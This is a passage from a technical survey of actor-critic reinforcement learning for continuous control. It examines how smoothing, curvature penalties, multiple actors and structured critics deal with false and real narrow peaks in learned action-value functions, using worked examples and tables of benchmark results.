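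*Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) tested spectral normalization on the actor and the critic in two sets of simulated control tasks, with ten updates per time step. It helped most in networks whose activation functions are ratios of polynomials with learned, constrained coefficients. Without periodic resets, these networks earned higher returns on both sets of tasks than ReLU networks with the same normalization. Returns don't show whether the critic became flatter over actions.

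Evidence on the action gradient itself is scarce. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) examines it for several kinds of critic, but the spectrally normalized TD3 critic collapsed on both test tasks.

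## What do averaging over nearby actions and curvature penalties add?

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization limit how steep the critic can be. Averaging instead replaces the critic's value at an action with the mean over nearby actions, which shrinks narrow peaks much more than broad ones. Curvature penalties discourage upward curvature, because the critic must curve upwards somewhere between two separate peaks.

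### Averaging the worked example

Take the critic from earlier, a true hill 1 − a² with a false bump of height 0.5 and standard deviation 0.02 at torque 0.6. Replace Q(a) by the mean of Q(a + ε), where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2. Averaging a bell curve with normal noise gives a wider bell curve of the same area, so the bump's new height is

0.5 × 0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.05

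Averaging widens the bump to a standard deviation of about 0.2. It lowers the hill by σ² = 0.04 everywhere without changing its shape. The bump's steepest slope is now 0.15, at a torque where the hill falls with a slope of 0.8, so the bump no longer creates a maximum. The averaged critic's only maximum is at a torque of 0.004, and an actor that starts at 0.9 reaches it.

Averaging multiplies a wave of frequency ω in the critic by exp(−σ²ω²/2), while a plain gradient penalty with weight λ divides it by 1 + λω². With λ = σ²/2 = 0.02, the two have almost the same effect on slow waves, but averaging shrinks fast waves much more. The penalty would leave the bump 0.08 high and divide the ripple 0.01 sin(100a) by about 200, whereas averaging removes the ripple almost entirely.

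Neither averaging over nearby actions nor a curvature penalty removes broad errors. If the false bump has a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging reduces its height only from 0.5 to 0.35. The action that maximizes the critic moves from 0.51 to 0.37, where the actor earns 0.87 instead of 0.74.

### Where the averaging happens

TD3 averages over nearby actions only in the critic's training target, by adding noise to the next action (*target policy smoothing*). The noise normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is clipped at ±0.5. If the actor chooses an action on the narrow bump in the next state, the noise cuts the mean error in the previous action's target from the 0.45 calculated earlier to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. However, the target now also has an error of about 0.04 when the actor chooses 0.5, which is off the bump, so the noise replaces large errors in a few states with small errors in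 more states.

The bump stays in the critic because the noise applies to the action in the next state, not to the action the critic is learning to evaluate. The actor still follows the gradient of the unaveraged critic and stops at 0.6.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, instead train a network to output the averaged value directly. Their policy samples its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s). The smoothed value Q̃(s,a) is the expected return if the first action comes from a normal distribution centred on a and later actions come from the policy. It has its own Bellman equation:

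Q̃(s,a) = E[ r̃ + γ Q̃(s̃′, μ(s̃′)) ]

Here r̃ and s̃′ are the reward and next state that follow a sampled action ã near a. Training adds noise to a recorded action, say 0.5, to get a "phantom" action, say 0.63, and moves the network's estimate at 0.63 towards the target for 0.5. A weight on each example corrects for how often the recorded action appears in the data.

This averages the true value but not the errors of the network that learns it, so the network can still have a false bump. Phantom actions make that less likely because they spread the training examples across small gaps between recorded actions. Nachum and colleagues also describe training an ordinary critic first and then fitting a second network to the critic's average over sampled actions, though they don't use this method in their experiments. It would also average the first critic's errors.

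Their policy also learns how much noise to use. They prove that the derivative of Q̃ with respect to the covariance is half its second derivative with respect to the action. On the averaged hill the curvature is −2, so the derivative is −1, and lowering σ² by 0.01 raises the value by 0.01. Training therefore favors less noise at any smooth maximum, which weakens the averaging. In the worked example, the bump becomes a maximum again once σ falls below about 0.07. An actor already at 0 stays there, but one still at 0.9 would now stop at the bump.

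*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* puts the noise into the Bellman equation itself:

Qσ(s,a) = E[ r + γ Qσ(s′, π(s′) + σw) ], with w drawn from a standard normal distribution

This is the ordinary action value of a policy that always adds noise to its output. The resulting algorithm, Soft DDPG, has nearly the same target as TD3, except that TD3 also limits the size of the noise and takes the lower of two critics. The larger change is in the actor's update. Soft DDPG doesn't differentiate the critic with respect to the action. It samples actions ã around the actor's output a and estimates the slope from the critic's values:

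slope ≈ mean of (ã − a) Q(s,ã) / σ²

On average, the sampled slope equals the slope of the averaged critic, so here the actor climbs the averaged critic, which has no bump. At torque 0.58, on the side of the bump, the original critic's slope is about +14, which pushes the actor up the bump. With σ = 0.2, the sampled slope averages about −1.1, which pushes the actor towards the true peak.

Band-limited soft actor-critic, a 2020 variant of SAC, removes high frequencies from the critic instead. Averaging with normal noise weakens waves more as their frequency rises, but a filter that deletes every wave above some frequency and keeps the rest leaves ripples around a narrow bump. For example, if the critic is otherwise flat, deleting all waves with ω above 10 reduces the bump's height to about 0.08 but adds small maxima on both sides.

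### Can averaging create a maximum?

Nachum and colleagues list as an advantage of smoothed values that they "cannot add but can only remove local minima". The same reasoning would apply to the maxima where an actor gets stuck. The claim is right for a single action dimension, as in their illustration. At a maximum, the slope changes from positive to negative. The slope of the averaged function is the average of the original slope, and averaging with normal noise can't increase the number of times a function changes sign.

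With two torques, the claim is false. Take

Q(u,v) = 0.2u + 0.5 cos(πu) + 0.5 (1 − cos(πu)) exp(−v² / (2 × 0.02²)) − v²

Away from v = 0, the exponential is nearly zero, and the landscape has a broad hill centred near u = 0. On the line v = 0, the cosines cancel and leave Q = 0.2u + 0.5, which forms a narrow ridge. The function's only maximum is 0.7, at (1, 0), because Q increases towards the ridge from every point off it, and increases along the ridge up to u = 1.

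Now average with σ = 0.2 in both torques. The narrow ridge keeps about 10% of its height, while the broad hill keeps 82%. The slope along v = 0 becomes

0.2 − 1.16 sin(πu)

This slope changes from positive to negative at u ≈ 0.06, so averaging has created a second maximum. An actor that starts at (0.5, 0) would climb to 0.7 on the original function, but on the averaged one it moves back to u ≈ 0.06, where the original function equals 0.51.

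Whether this new maximum is spurious depends on whether the robot's final policy acts with noise. If it acts without noise, the true value has no peak at 0.06. If it always acts with noise of 0.2, the robot would keep falling off the ridge, so the hill is the better place.

### Soft DDPG's results

The one-step reward from earlier, positive in a narrow interval around 0.5 and flat elsewhere, shows why Soft DDPG samples nearby actions. Suppose the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the actor outputs 0.1. With σ = 0.2, the averaged reward rises toward the interval with a slope of 0.27. But only about 1 in 36 samples lands inside the interval, so a small set of samples will often miss it entirely. If the actor outputs −0.5 instead, the slope is only about 0.00002.

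*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient* trains both algorithms on this reward and plots the critics. DDPG's critic varies irregularly across the range, while Soft DDPG's follows the rewarded region more closely. Soft DDPG's better fit probably comes from steadier targets or from the different actions its actor tried. The noise in the Bellman equation can't explain it by itself, because the task has only one state. The discounted value of the next state is therefore the same for every action, and the exact Qσ is the reward plus a constant, with the same vertical sides.

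The main experiments compare Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated robot tasks, each run with its ordinary reward and with a reward that changes in steps. Soft DDPG had the higher mean return on six of the seven stepped versions but only two of the ordinary ones. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds for five of the tasks. The two versions of a task use different reward scales.

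| Task | Stepped reward, DDPG | Stepped reward, Soft DDPG | Ordinary reward, DDPG | Ordinary reward, Soft DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 | 1,704 ± 697 | 3,742 ± 721 |
| Hopper | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 | 1,244 ± 567 | 884 ± 144 |
| Walker2d | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 | 2,218 ± 1,037 | 1,650 ± 382 |
| Humanoid | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 | 2,496 ± 695 | 438 ± 3 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 | 280 ± 35 | 9,343 ± 22 |

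The paper attributes the losses on ordinary rewards to the bias that smoothing introduces. On the hill 1 − a², for example, noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 at every step, or 4 in total if γ = 0.99. Noise in the sampled slope may be another cause. If the critic's value is about 100 at every nearby action, a single sample of the slope has a standard deviation of 100/0.2 = 500. Averaging over 100 states with ten samples each reduces this to about 16, still far more than a typical slope of 1 or 2. Subtracting the critic's value at the actor's own action would remove most of this noise, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. The problem should grow with the number of torques, which fits the failure on Humanoid, which has 17, but not the success on Ant, which has eight.

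The paper also proves that Qσ stays close to the ordinary action value if σ is small, but the proof assumes that the reward changes gradually with the action, and the stepped rewards don't. The baseline is DDPG, not TD3, so the experiments can't separate the effect of noise in the target from that of the sampled actor update.

### How far the best action moves with the state

TD3 already averages its targets over nearby actions, so its critics can be used to test what that averaging fails to remove. Two 2026 papers measured the curvature of such critics. Both aim for smooth control, because motor commands that jitter from one step to the next wear out real machines. Neither tries to detect or remove spurious maxima, or compares the critic's maxima with true values.

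*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* proposes a method called PAVE. It starts from the *greedy action* a\*(s), the action with the highest estimate in state s. Inside the action range, the critic's slope there is zero:

∇aQ(s, a\*(s)) = 0

This holds in every state, so the left side doesn't change as s changes. Differentiating it with respect to s gives

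∇²saQ + ∇²aaQ · ∇s a\* = 0, and so ∇s a\* = −(∇²aaQ)⁻¹ ∇²saQ

The mixed derivative ∇²saQ measures how fast the action gradient changes with the state. If its size is at most M, and the critic curves downwards at the maximum by at least μ in every direction, the greedy action moves by at most M/μ per unit change in state.

The bound explains why a flat critic is no cure for jitter. Halving all the critic's values halves both M and μ and leaves the ratio as it was. A gradient penalty can even raise the ratio. Suppose the targets are

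1 − a² + 0.1 a sin(10s)

where the last term is a small error that varies with the state. The greedy torque is 0.05 sin(10s). M is 1 and μ is 2, so the torque moves by at most 0.5 per unit of state. Now add the plain penalty with λ = 0.1 at recorded actions that are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2. As in the Fisher-BRC example, the penalised critic keeps 2/7 of the linear term and only 1/6 of the quadratic one. The ratio rises from 0.5 to (2/7)/(1/3) ≈ 0.86. The critic is flatter everywhere, and its best action swings almost twice as far.

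The bound can fail when the critic has more than one peak. If the height of the narrow bump at 0.6 equals the state s and the hill is as before, the greedy action jumps from 0 to 0.6 when s passes 0.36. Yet on either side of the jump, M is at most about 3.3 and μ at least 2 at the greedy action, so the bound would allow the action to move only 1.7 per unit of state. The derivation follows one maximum as the state changes and doesn't cover a switch to another. It also excludes maxima at the limits of the action range. The paper argues that actors rarely reach those limits in practice, but *POISE* (2026) reports that on four of six tasks, 24% to 32% of the action values that trained TD3 actors chose were above 0.95 in absolute value.

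### PAVE's penalties and the comparison with other critics

PAVE adds three terms to the critic's loss:

- a penalty on the change in the action gradient when small random noise is added to the state, which lowers M;
- a penalty on the change in the action gradient between one state and the next in a recorded episode, which also lowers M;
- a curvature penalty, max(0, vᵀ ∇²aaQ v + 1), where v is a random list of +1s and −1s.

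The curvature term is zero where the critic curves downwards strongly enough and grows where it curves upwards. Computing it requires second derivatives, so the critics use SiLU units, a smooth variant of the rectified linear unit.

In the worked example, the curvature term is zero for the true hill, whose curvature is −2 everywhere. The bump also curves downwards at its top, but its lower sides curve upwards, with curvature as high as 556. The bump adds about 15 to the term under uniform sampling, and about 0.8 if the recorded actions are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2. A curvature penalty can therefore act strongly against a narrow false peak, even though a sharp peak improves the bound, since a large μ keeps the greedy action from moving much.

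With several torques, the curvature penalty is weaker than it looks, because on average it measures the sum of the curvatures. If the critic has a curvature of −8 along one of seven torques and +1 along each of the other six, with no cross terms, the sum is −2 and the penalty is zero, even though the critic curves upwards along those six.

The paper compares PAVE with two critics that only limit steepness. All three use TD3 and are tested on LunarLander (a simulated craft that has to land) and Walker2d. In the table, "Concave" is the share of visited states and actions where the critic bends downwards in every direction.

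| Critic | Return, LunarLander | Return, Walker2d | Concave, LunarLander | Concave, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 228 | 4,834 | 35% | 14% |
| Spectral normalization | −970 | 14 | 40% | 18% |
| Gradient penalty | 202 | 5,011 | 37% | 15% |
| PAVE | 264 | 5,563 | 84% | 64% |

The spectrally normalized agent output almost constant actions, so it got a perfect smoothness score but earned no reward. *POISE* tested a milder version on all six tasks, normalizing only the second-to-last layer. This version's returns stayed close to ordinary TD3's, and it reduced jitter by at most 36%. The two results would be compatible if the first agent's critic had more normalized layers, since normalizing every layer also hurt in the Atari experiments.

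The paper concludes that the gradient penalty left the curvature at its original level. This is a stronger claim than its data support, because the share of concave points depends only on the sign of the curvature, not its size. A penalty that halved the height of every hill and valley would leave that share unchanged. But it would also leave the same number of maxima, which is what matters for an actor that follows slopes. None of the weights from 0.01 to 1 made the agent smoother than ordinary TD3 on LunarLander, and with a weight of 10 its return on Walker2d fell to 484.

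The evidence that PAVE's terms work for the stated reason is mixed. On Walker2d, the two terms that lower M reduced the jitter score from 1.99 to 1.50 in one experiment, but raised it from 1.83 to 2.10 in a repeat on different hardware. Adding the curvature term lowered the score both times, to 1.27 and 1.48. The bound predicts that lowering M alone can fail, but getting opposite results from the same comparison also suggests a lot of chance variation.

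### POISE: one penalty for both quantities

PAVE penalises the change in the action gradient equally wherever it occurs. *POISE* argues that the same change matters more where the critic is flat. Let u be the change in the action gradient at the old greedy action when the state changes from s to s′, and let B be the critic's curvature there with its sign reversed, so that B is positive at a maximum. To a first approximation, the greedy action moves by B⁻¹u. If the actor keeps the old action anyway, it loses

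Q(s′, a\*(s′)) − Q(s′, a\*(s)) ≈ ½ uᵀ B⁻¹ u

With one torque and u = 0.2, a curvature of 2 gives a movement of 0.1 and a loss of 0.01. A curvature of 0.2 gives a movement of 1, half the torque range, and a loss of 0.1.

The penalty is this loss, without the ½, computed at recorded transitions and at artificial neighbouring states, where random sign flips change the direction of the recorded movement. Real critics often bend upwards, which would make the loss negative and favour the wrong shape. POISE therefore takes the absolute value of each curvature and sets a minimum. It then scales the result by the critic's average curvature, so that the penalty keeps its weight relative to the temporal-difference loss when the scale of the rewards changes.

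Across six tasks with TD3, POISE reduced the jitter score by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. Returns changed little on four tasks, rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose the penalty's weight for each task on the same seeds that they report. With one weight fixed in advance, jitter fell by a similar factor (6.2), but the return on Hopper was 26% below ordinary TD3's. On five new seeds with the per-task weights, POISE had a higher return than TD3 on Hopper (3,504 against 2,692) and a lower one on Walker2d (3,718 against 4,092). The effect on returns, unlike the effect on jitter, is evidently smaller than the variation between seeds.

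When the researchers blocked the part of the training signal that changes the critic's curvature, the jitter returned to about TD3's level. Most of the penalty's benefit therefore comes from raising the curvature along the directions in which the greedy action would otherwise move, which is the opposite of what a gradient penalty does. With the penalty, a training update took 2.9 times as long as TD3's on tasks with one torque and 5.7 times as long with eight. PAVE's updates took 3.6 to 3.8 times as long as TD3's on all the tasks.

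### Fewer peaks, but not known to be the right ones

These measurements still bear on spurious maxima, because a critic that is concave (bends downwards in every direction) at every action in the range has only one maximum. If it had two, its value would dip somewhere along the straight line between them, and a dip bends upwards. *POISE* measured concavity along test episodes and the distance from the actor's action to the maximum reached by ascending from it. Each cell gives the values for ordinary TD3, PAVE and POISE, in that order.

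| Task | States where the critic is not concave | Distance from actor to maximum | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 60% / 25% / 0% | 0.73 / 0.42 / 0.10 | 214 / 252 / 240 |
| Hopper | 75% / 20% / 8% | 1.07 / 0.37 / 0.19 | 3,595 / 2,840 / 3,208 |
| Walker2d | 82% / 63% / 0% | 1.25 / 1.16 / 0.14 | 4,596 / 5,501 / 4,503 |
| Ant | 82% / 32% / 0% | 1.22 / 0.48 / 0.09 | 4,856 / 5,583 / 5,559 |

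These are among the most direct signs so far that ordinary TD3's actors stop short of their critics' maxima on benchmark tasks. A distance of 1.07 on Hopper is large when each of its three torques runs from −1 to 1. Target policy smoothing was active throughout, so it doesn't produce concave critics by itself. The paper also plots the critic along one direction of the action space over a test episode on Hopper. TD3's critic has several ridges, and its greedy action jumps between them from step to step. POISE's critic has one ridge, which the actor follows with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.62 for TD3.

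SAC's actors were smoother than TD3's on five of the six tasks even without a penalty. *POISE* suggests that this is because SAC's actor moves towards a distribution proportional to exp(Q). The mean of that distribution averages over actions, so it shifts gradually when one ridge of Q rises above another, whereas the single best action jumps.

It is harder to tell whether the lost ridges were false. A concave critic can have its maximum in the wrong place. If the true value is 1 − a² and the critic has learned 1 − (a − 0.5)², the critic is concave everywhere, but the actor ends at 0.5, where the true value is only 0.75. The penalties could also have flattened real peaks, for instance in the hanging-pole state, where full torque in either direction is about equally good. Both papers measured concavity only at the actions the actors took, so a false peak elsewhere would not affect the percentages.

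Between TD3 and POISE, the actor's distance to its critic's maximum fell by a factor of 5 to 14 on these four tasks, while returns changed by −11% to +14%. This weakly suggests that many of the maxima TD3's actors missed weren't worth reaching, because an actor that reaches its critic's maximum should have earned clearly more if those maxima had been real and much better. That would fit the earlier result that exact search over the critic helped little on most tasks. The penalty may instead have made the critic less accurate, cancelling the gain from a better search. Measuring true returns at the maxima of both critics would distinguish these explanations.

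## What happens when the true value function has narrow peaks?

Gradient penalties, spectral normalization and averaging all work best when the true value changes gradually with the action. In some tasks, good actions lie in a narrow range with much worse actions on both sides, so an accurate critic has to be steep there.

### Where real narrow peaks come from

Physical contact is one source of narrow peaks. A robot's foot that just touches the ground can push off, but a foot a millimetre higher can't. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) points out that such grazing contacts make the dynamics discontinuous, so the critic's true Lipschitz constant over actions may not exist. The paper reports little trouble from this in practice, because exploration noise spreads the samples widely enough for a moderate slope between them to describe the value well. This explanation doesn't cover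 a peak much narrower than the noise. The theorem behind the gradient penalty of Gao and colleagues also excludes these cases, because it requires a reward with a bounded slope.

Manipulation is another source of narrow peaks. Besides peg insertion, Jain and colleagues mention surgical robots, where nearby motions have very different values, and robot hands, where similar movements can grasp an object, miss it or drop it. Safety limits and worn hardware can also rule out parts of the action range. In Jain and colleagues' restricted versions of Hopper and Walker2d, an invalid action produces no torque for 0.008 seconds.

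Sparse rewards make the true value a step function of the action. If the only reward comes at the goal, an action's value depends on how many steps the robot still needs, which is a whole number. Torques of 0.30 and 0.31 that both reach the goal in ten steps have the same value, so the slope between them is zero. *The problem with DDPG* shows that this can cause a deadlock. The actor stops where the slope is zero, so the critic's targets stop changing and the slope stays at zero. When the researchers replaced the data-collecting policy with the optimal one after 20,000 steps, the stuck runs did not recover. Their proofs assume perfect function approximation, so the deadlock doesn't depend on any error in the critic.

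The last source of narrow peaks is a discrete choice made in a continuous space. A recommender system can describe each film by a list of numbers, let the actor output any such list, and recommend the nearest film. The value is then constant around each film and jumps at the midpoint between neighboring films. With 50 films spaced evenly along one dimension from −1 to 1, each would get a strip 0.04 wide.

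### How smoothing flattens a real peak

Suppose a one-step task is to insert a peg by choosing a single torque between −1 and 1. The peg goes in, earning a reward of 1, only if the torque is within 0.02 of 0.5. An easier option is a broad hill of reward that peaks at 0.5 when the torque is −0.5 and falls to zero at torques of −1 and 0. The hill's slope never exceeds 2. Every other torque earns nothing.

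A critic that rises from 0 at 0.48 to 1 at 0.5 needs a slope of at least 50. In general, a peak of height h that falls to zero within a distance w needs a slope of at least h/w. A critic whose slope stays below h/w must underestimate the peak or overestimate the actions beside it. Any continuous critic is also wrong by at least 0.5 right next to the reward's vertical edges, however steep the critic is.

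With a smaller slope limit K and uniform data, the critic with the smallest squared error does some of both. It replaces the strip with a tent of slope K and the same area, 0.04, so the tent's height is √(0.04K) for K up to 25, or 0.28 at K = 2. The table compares this with the remedies from earlier sections at the strengths used there.

| Remedy | Estimate at 0.5 (true value 1) | Estimate at −0.5 (true value 0.5) |
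|---|---|---|
| None, perfect critic | 1 | 0.50 |
| Slope limit of 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Plain gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Averaging, σ = 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

With any of the three remedies, the critic gives the easy option the higher value, so an actor that maximises the critic perfectly earns 0.5 instead of 1. Ranking the two options correctly would require a slope limit above 6.25 or averaging noise below about 0.03, but those settings would also let through more false peaks. The peg's strip is about as wide as the narrow false bump from the earlier example, so a slope limit can't flatten the bump without also flattening the strip.

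Smoothing a jump can also help the actor by giving it a slope to climb where the true reward is flat, as in Soft DDPG's one-step task. *CACTO-BIC* (2026) describes a similar benefit for a value function over states. In its toy problem, a trajectory optimiser converges to one of two local solutions depending on the starting state, and the value jumps at the border between the two regions of starting states. The critic smooths this jump, and the actor learns from the resulting slope to steer from the worse side to the better one.

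One compromise is to vary the limit. *L2C2* (2022) argues that a single global limit reduces expressiveness, and that the limit should be loose where a small change in state makes the policy or the value change sharply. The same idea applied to actions would allow a slope of up to 50 near the peg and up to 2 elsewhere, but the designer would have to know where the real peaks are.

### SAVO: several actors on pruned landscapes

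Jain and colleagues leave the critic steep and strengthen the search. Their method, SAVO (successive actors for value optimization), trains an ordinary actor, then further actors on landscapes with the lower parts removed. If an earlier actor has found the action a†, the next one climbs the *surrogate*

Ψ(s,a) = max{ Q(s,a), Q(s,a†) }

This raises the value of every action worse than a† to the same level. Each later surrogate uses the best action that any earlier actor has found. The agent then evaluates all the actors' proposals with the original critic and takes the one with the highest estimate, which is never lower than the first actor's.

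The paper proves that the number of local optima can't increase from one surrogate to the next. Raising low values to a constant can remove a maximum but can't create one, as long as the flat region isn't counted as a maximum. In the peg task, if the first actor stops at −0.5, the surrogate is 0.5 everywhere except on the strip around 0.5, where it is 1, so the easy option no longer attracts the second actor.

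However, the surrogate is flat on 98% of the range, so gradient ascent makes no progress there. Jain and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate each surrogate, and train the actor by gradient ascent on that smoother network. The theorem covers only the exact surrogate. The network also learns from just two actions per state, the agent's current choice and the actor's own proposal, so it has no direct information about the peg until one of these lands on the strip. Even so, the approximation clearly helped, especially in the tasks with discrete choices. Smoothing the surrogates is safer than smoothing the critic, because the final choice between proposals still uses the unsmoothed estimates.

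For the same reason, SAVO drops the noise that Fujimoto and colleagues add to the next action in TD3's target. Putting the noise back lowered SAVO's scores. Jain and colleagues explain that the noise makes the learned values inaccurate when nearby actions have very different values, as in the peg example.

They tested SAVO on restricted robot tasks, a grid maze in which the agent must choose the right tool to clear each mine, and recommender systems with 10,000 items. They compared it with these alternatives:

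- TD3 with one actor;
- one actor plus random samples around its output (Wolpertinger);
- an ensemble of independent actors;
- the cross-entropy method;
- two versions of greedy actor-critic, which trains the actor towards the best of many sampled actions.

SAVO performed best overall across seven tasks with ten seeds each. In a separate comparison on simulated robots, adding actors raised the return from 1,108 to 2,927 and then 3,517, while the time to choose an action rose from 0.062 to 0.088 and then 0.122 seconds. SAVO also learned faster than TD3 to open a door, hammer a nail and turn a pen with a robot hand. Periodically resetting TD3's networks didn't improve its results in the maze, so a bad start to training was probably not the only problem there.

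### What SAVO does with a false peak

SAVO assumes that a higher estimate means a better action. On the critic with the narrow bump, an actor that starts at 0.3 ends at the true optimum, 0, where the estimate is 1. The surrogate then raises every estimate below 1 to 1, which flattens the true peak and leaves only the false bump, which reaches 1.14 at 0.599. If the second actor finds the bump, the agent chooses it and earns 0.64 instead of 1. The theorem still holds because the surrogate has fewer optima than the critic, even though the only one left is false.

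None of Jain and colleagues' experiments includes a known spurious maximum, and they don't compare the critic's estimates at the chosen actions with real returns. They do train the surrogates with two critics, as TD3 does, and SAVO learns online. Either can limit the damage from a false peak. SAVO's higher returns suggest that the maxima TD3 missed on these tasks were mostly real, which is plausible because the restrictions were designed to create real peaks.

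### A critic that exposes its own maximum

*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* removes the search altogether. Its method, Q3C, builds on an idea from 1993 called *wire-fitting*. For each state, the network outputs N *control points*, which are actions aᵢ with estimated values qᵢ. The critic's estimate for any other action is a weighted average of these values:

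Q(s,a) = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / ( ‖a − aᵢ‖² + c(q_max − qᵢ) )

A weighted average can't exceed the largest qᵢ. At the control point with that value, the weight's denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the estimate equals q_max. The action with the highest estimate is therefore always a control point, and the agent can find it with no suboptimality gap by comparing N numbers.

The formula can still make a narrow peak too wide. With control points at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, values of 0, 0 and 1, and c = 0.01, the estimate is about 0.998 at 0.52 and still 0.68 at 0.3. To make the peak as narrow as the peg's strip, the network would have to place other control points right beside the one at the peak, but Q3C's training loss pushes the points apart to cover the action range. The agent can still act well, because it needs only the location of the best point.

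The table shows mean returns and standard deviations over ten seeds on three restricted tasks, two of them with tighter restrictions than Jain and colleagues used. NAF is an older method whose critic is a quadratic function of the action, so it has a single peak. RBF-DQN builds its critic from bell-shaped functions.

| Task | TD3 | NAF | RBF-DQN | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 783 ± 349 | 910 ± 120 | 862 ± 398 | 1,000 ± 0 |
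| HalfCheetah | 2,277 ± 2,037 | 4,867 ± 1,488 | 2,238 ± 3,227 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |
| Hopper | 1,407 ± 1,163 | 462 ± 389 | 1,641 ± 797 | 1,974 ± 1,170 |

Q3C's lead over TD3 is about 2.6 standard errors on HalfCheetah but only 1.1 on Hopper. NAF's result on HalfCheetah is surprising because its critic can only represent one peak. A critic that is easy to maximise may matter more there than an accurate one. On the ordinary versions of the environments, Q3C was about level with TD3 on Hopper (3,206 against 3,113) but behind on Ant (3,698 against 5,168).

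SAC also reached the paper's target return on all three restricted tasks, though more slowly than Q3C, while TD3 didn't reach it on any of them. So an actor that follows the critic's gradient can succeed on these tasks. However, Jain and colleagues found that SAC did better than TD3 on some restricted tasks and worse on others. Q3C keeps TD3's target noise, which SAVO removes, so a method can outperform TD3 without removing that noise. Like SAVO, Q3C would choose a false peak if the critic had one, and its experiments measured returns but not the critic's errors.

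### When the best action jumps

Perrin-Gilbert (2024), in *AFU*, explains why an actor can fall behind a critic that is learning correctly. Suppose the critic has a peak of height 1 at torque 0, and a second peak at 0.6 grows from 0.99 to 1.01 as new data come in. The critic's maximum rises smoothly by 0.01, but the best action jumps from 0 to 0.6. An actor that moves in small steps would have to cross the valley between the peaks. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025) proves a similar result for any continuous path between two such policies. It also shows that standard networks can't represent an optimal policy whose action jumps as the state changes, because their outputs vary continuously.

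AFU therefore never uses the actor's choice of action in its critic's target. It trains a separate network V(s) to estimate the critic's maximum, together with an advantage A(s,a) that training keeps at or below zero, so that V + A matches the targets for recorded actions. This alone would allow V to be too high, so AFU shrinks any update that would raise V, and V sinks until it is close to the true maximum. Because the regression uses only recorded actions, a false peak that the actor reaches elsewhere can't enter the targets directly.

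An actor still has to choose the actions, and Perrin-Gilbert shows how it can get stuck. His toy task has one state and one action between −1 and 1, with the reward

5 − 100(a − 0.1)² if a ≥ −0.6, and 0 otherwise

The best action, 0.1, earns 5. The reward is −44 at −0.6 and 0 just to the left of −0.6. SAC's critic learned this function very accurately, but its actor ended on the flat region to the left. Early in training, the actor spreads its actions widely, and the large losses on the right push it towards −1. Once the spread shrinks, the actor can't cross the steep edge at −0.6.

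The improved version, AFU-beta, also trains a network μ(s) to predict the best action, using regression on actions whose estimates exceed V. If an action's estimate is below V and the critic's gradient there points away from μ(s), AFU-beta removes the part that points away. When the action is a single torque, this removes the whole gradient. AFU-beta found the best action in the toy task, but it did about as well as the original version on seven standard robot tasks. Perrin-Gilbert suggests that local optima may be rare on those tasks. His fix also depends on the critic, since a false peak above V would pull μ(s) towards it.

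*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in a control problem whose objective has several optima over the action. The critic's mean squared error settled at about 0.0005, while the actor's was about 3.35. In one run, the actor and critic came very close to the true solution and then moved to a false one.

### Is the actor too weak or the critic wrong?

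If the actor misses real peaks in the true value function, it needs a better search and the critic should stay steep. A better search does harm if the critic has false peaks, because the critic itself needs correcting. Low returns can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a plot of the critic with several peaks.

The test that separates real peaks from spurious ones uses the many-start search and simulator resets described earlier. In each state, it takes the actor's own action and the highest-rated action the search finds, then compares the difference between the critic's estimates for the two actions with the difference between their actual returns.

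Some studies have carried out parts of this. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) compares its actor's action with the best one found by a many-start search, in 256 states at 200 points during training, but the search maximizes that method's own objective instead of a TD3 critic. *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) adjusts the chosen action with up to ten ascent steps on the critic and measures the return. The extra steps did not improve the return on Pendulum but improved it somewhat on Swimmer. A gain suggests that the higher estimates were real, but an ascent this short usually finds only the nearest peak.

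The table applies the full test to three examples. Each difference is the value at the searched action minus the value at the actor's action.

| Example | Actor's action | Searched action | Difference in estimate | Difference in true value | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin-Gilbert's toy task | −0.8 | 0.1 | +5 | +5 | Weak actor |
| Narrow bump, actor at the true optimum | 0 | 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.36 | Wrong critic |
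| Peg with a slope limit of 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Neither shows |

If both differences are clearly positive, the actor is too weak. Several actors, a wider search, control points or AFU-beta's correction should help, but a tighter slope limit could erase the peaks these methods are meant to find. If the estimate rises but the true value doesn't, the critic is wrong. A gradient penalty, averaging, or using the lowest estimate from several critics is then a better choice, along with collecting new data at the overrated actions.

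In the peg example, the actor is at the critic's maximum and the estimate there is correct, so both the suboptimality gap and the exploitation gap are zero. However, the critic underestimates an action that neither the actor nor the search would choose. Finding this error requires real episodes with other actions, such as random ones or a human operator's. If one of these episodes earns much more than the critic predicts, the slope limit should be loosened or the averaging noise reduced, and more data should be collected around that action. The exploration noise may also have to shrink, because at a noise level of 0.1 even an actor that outputs exactly 0.5 would hit the strip only 16% of the time.

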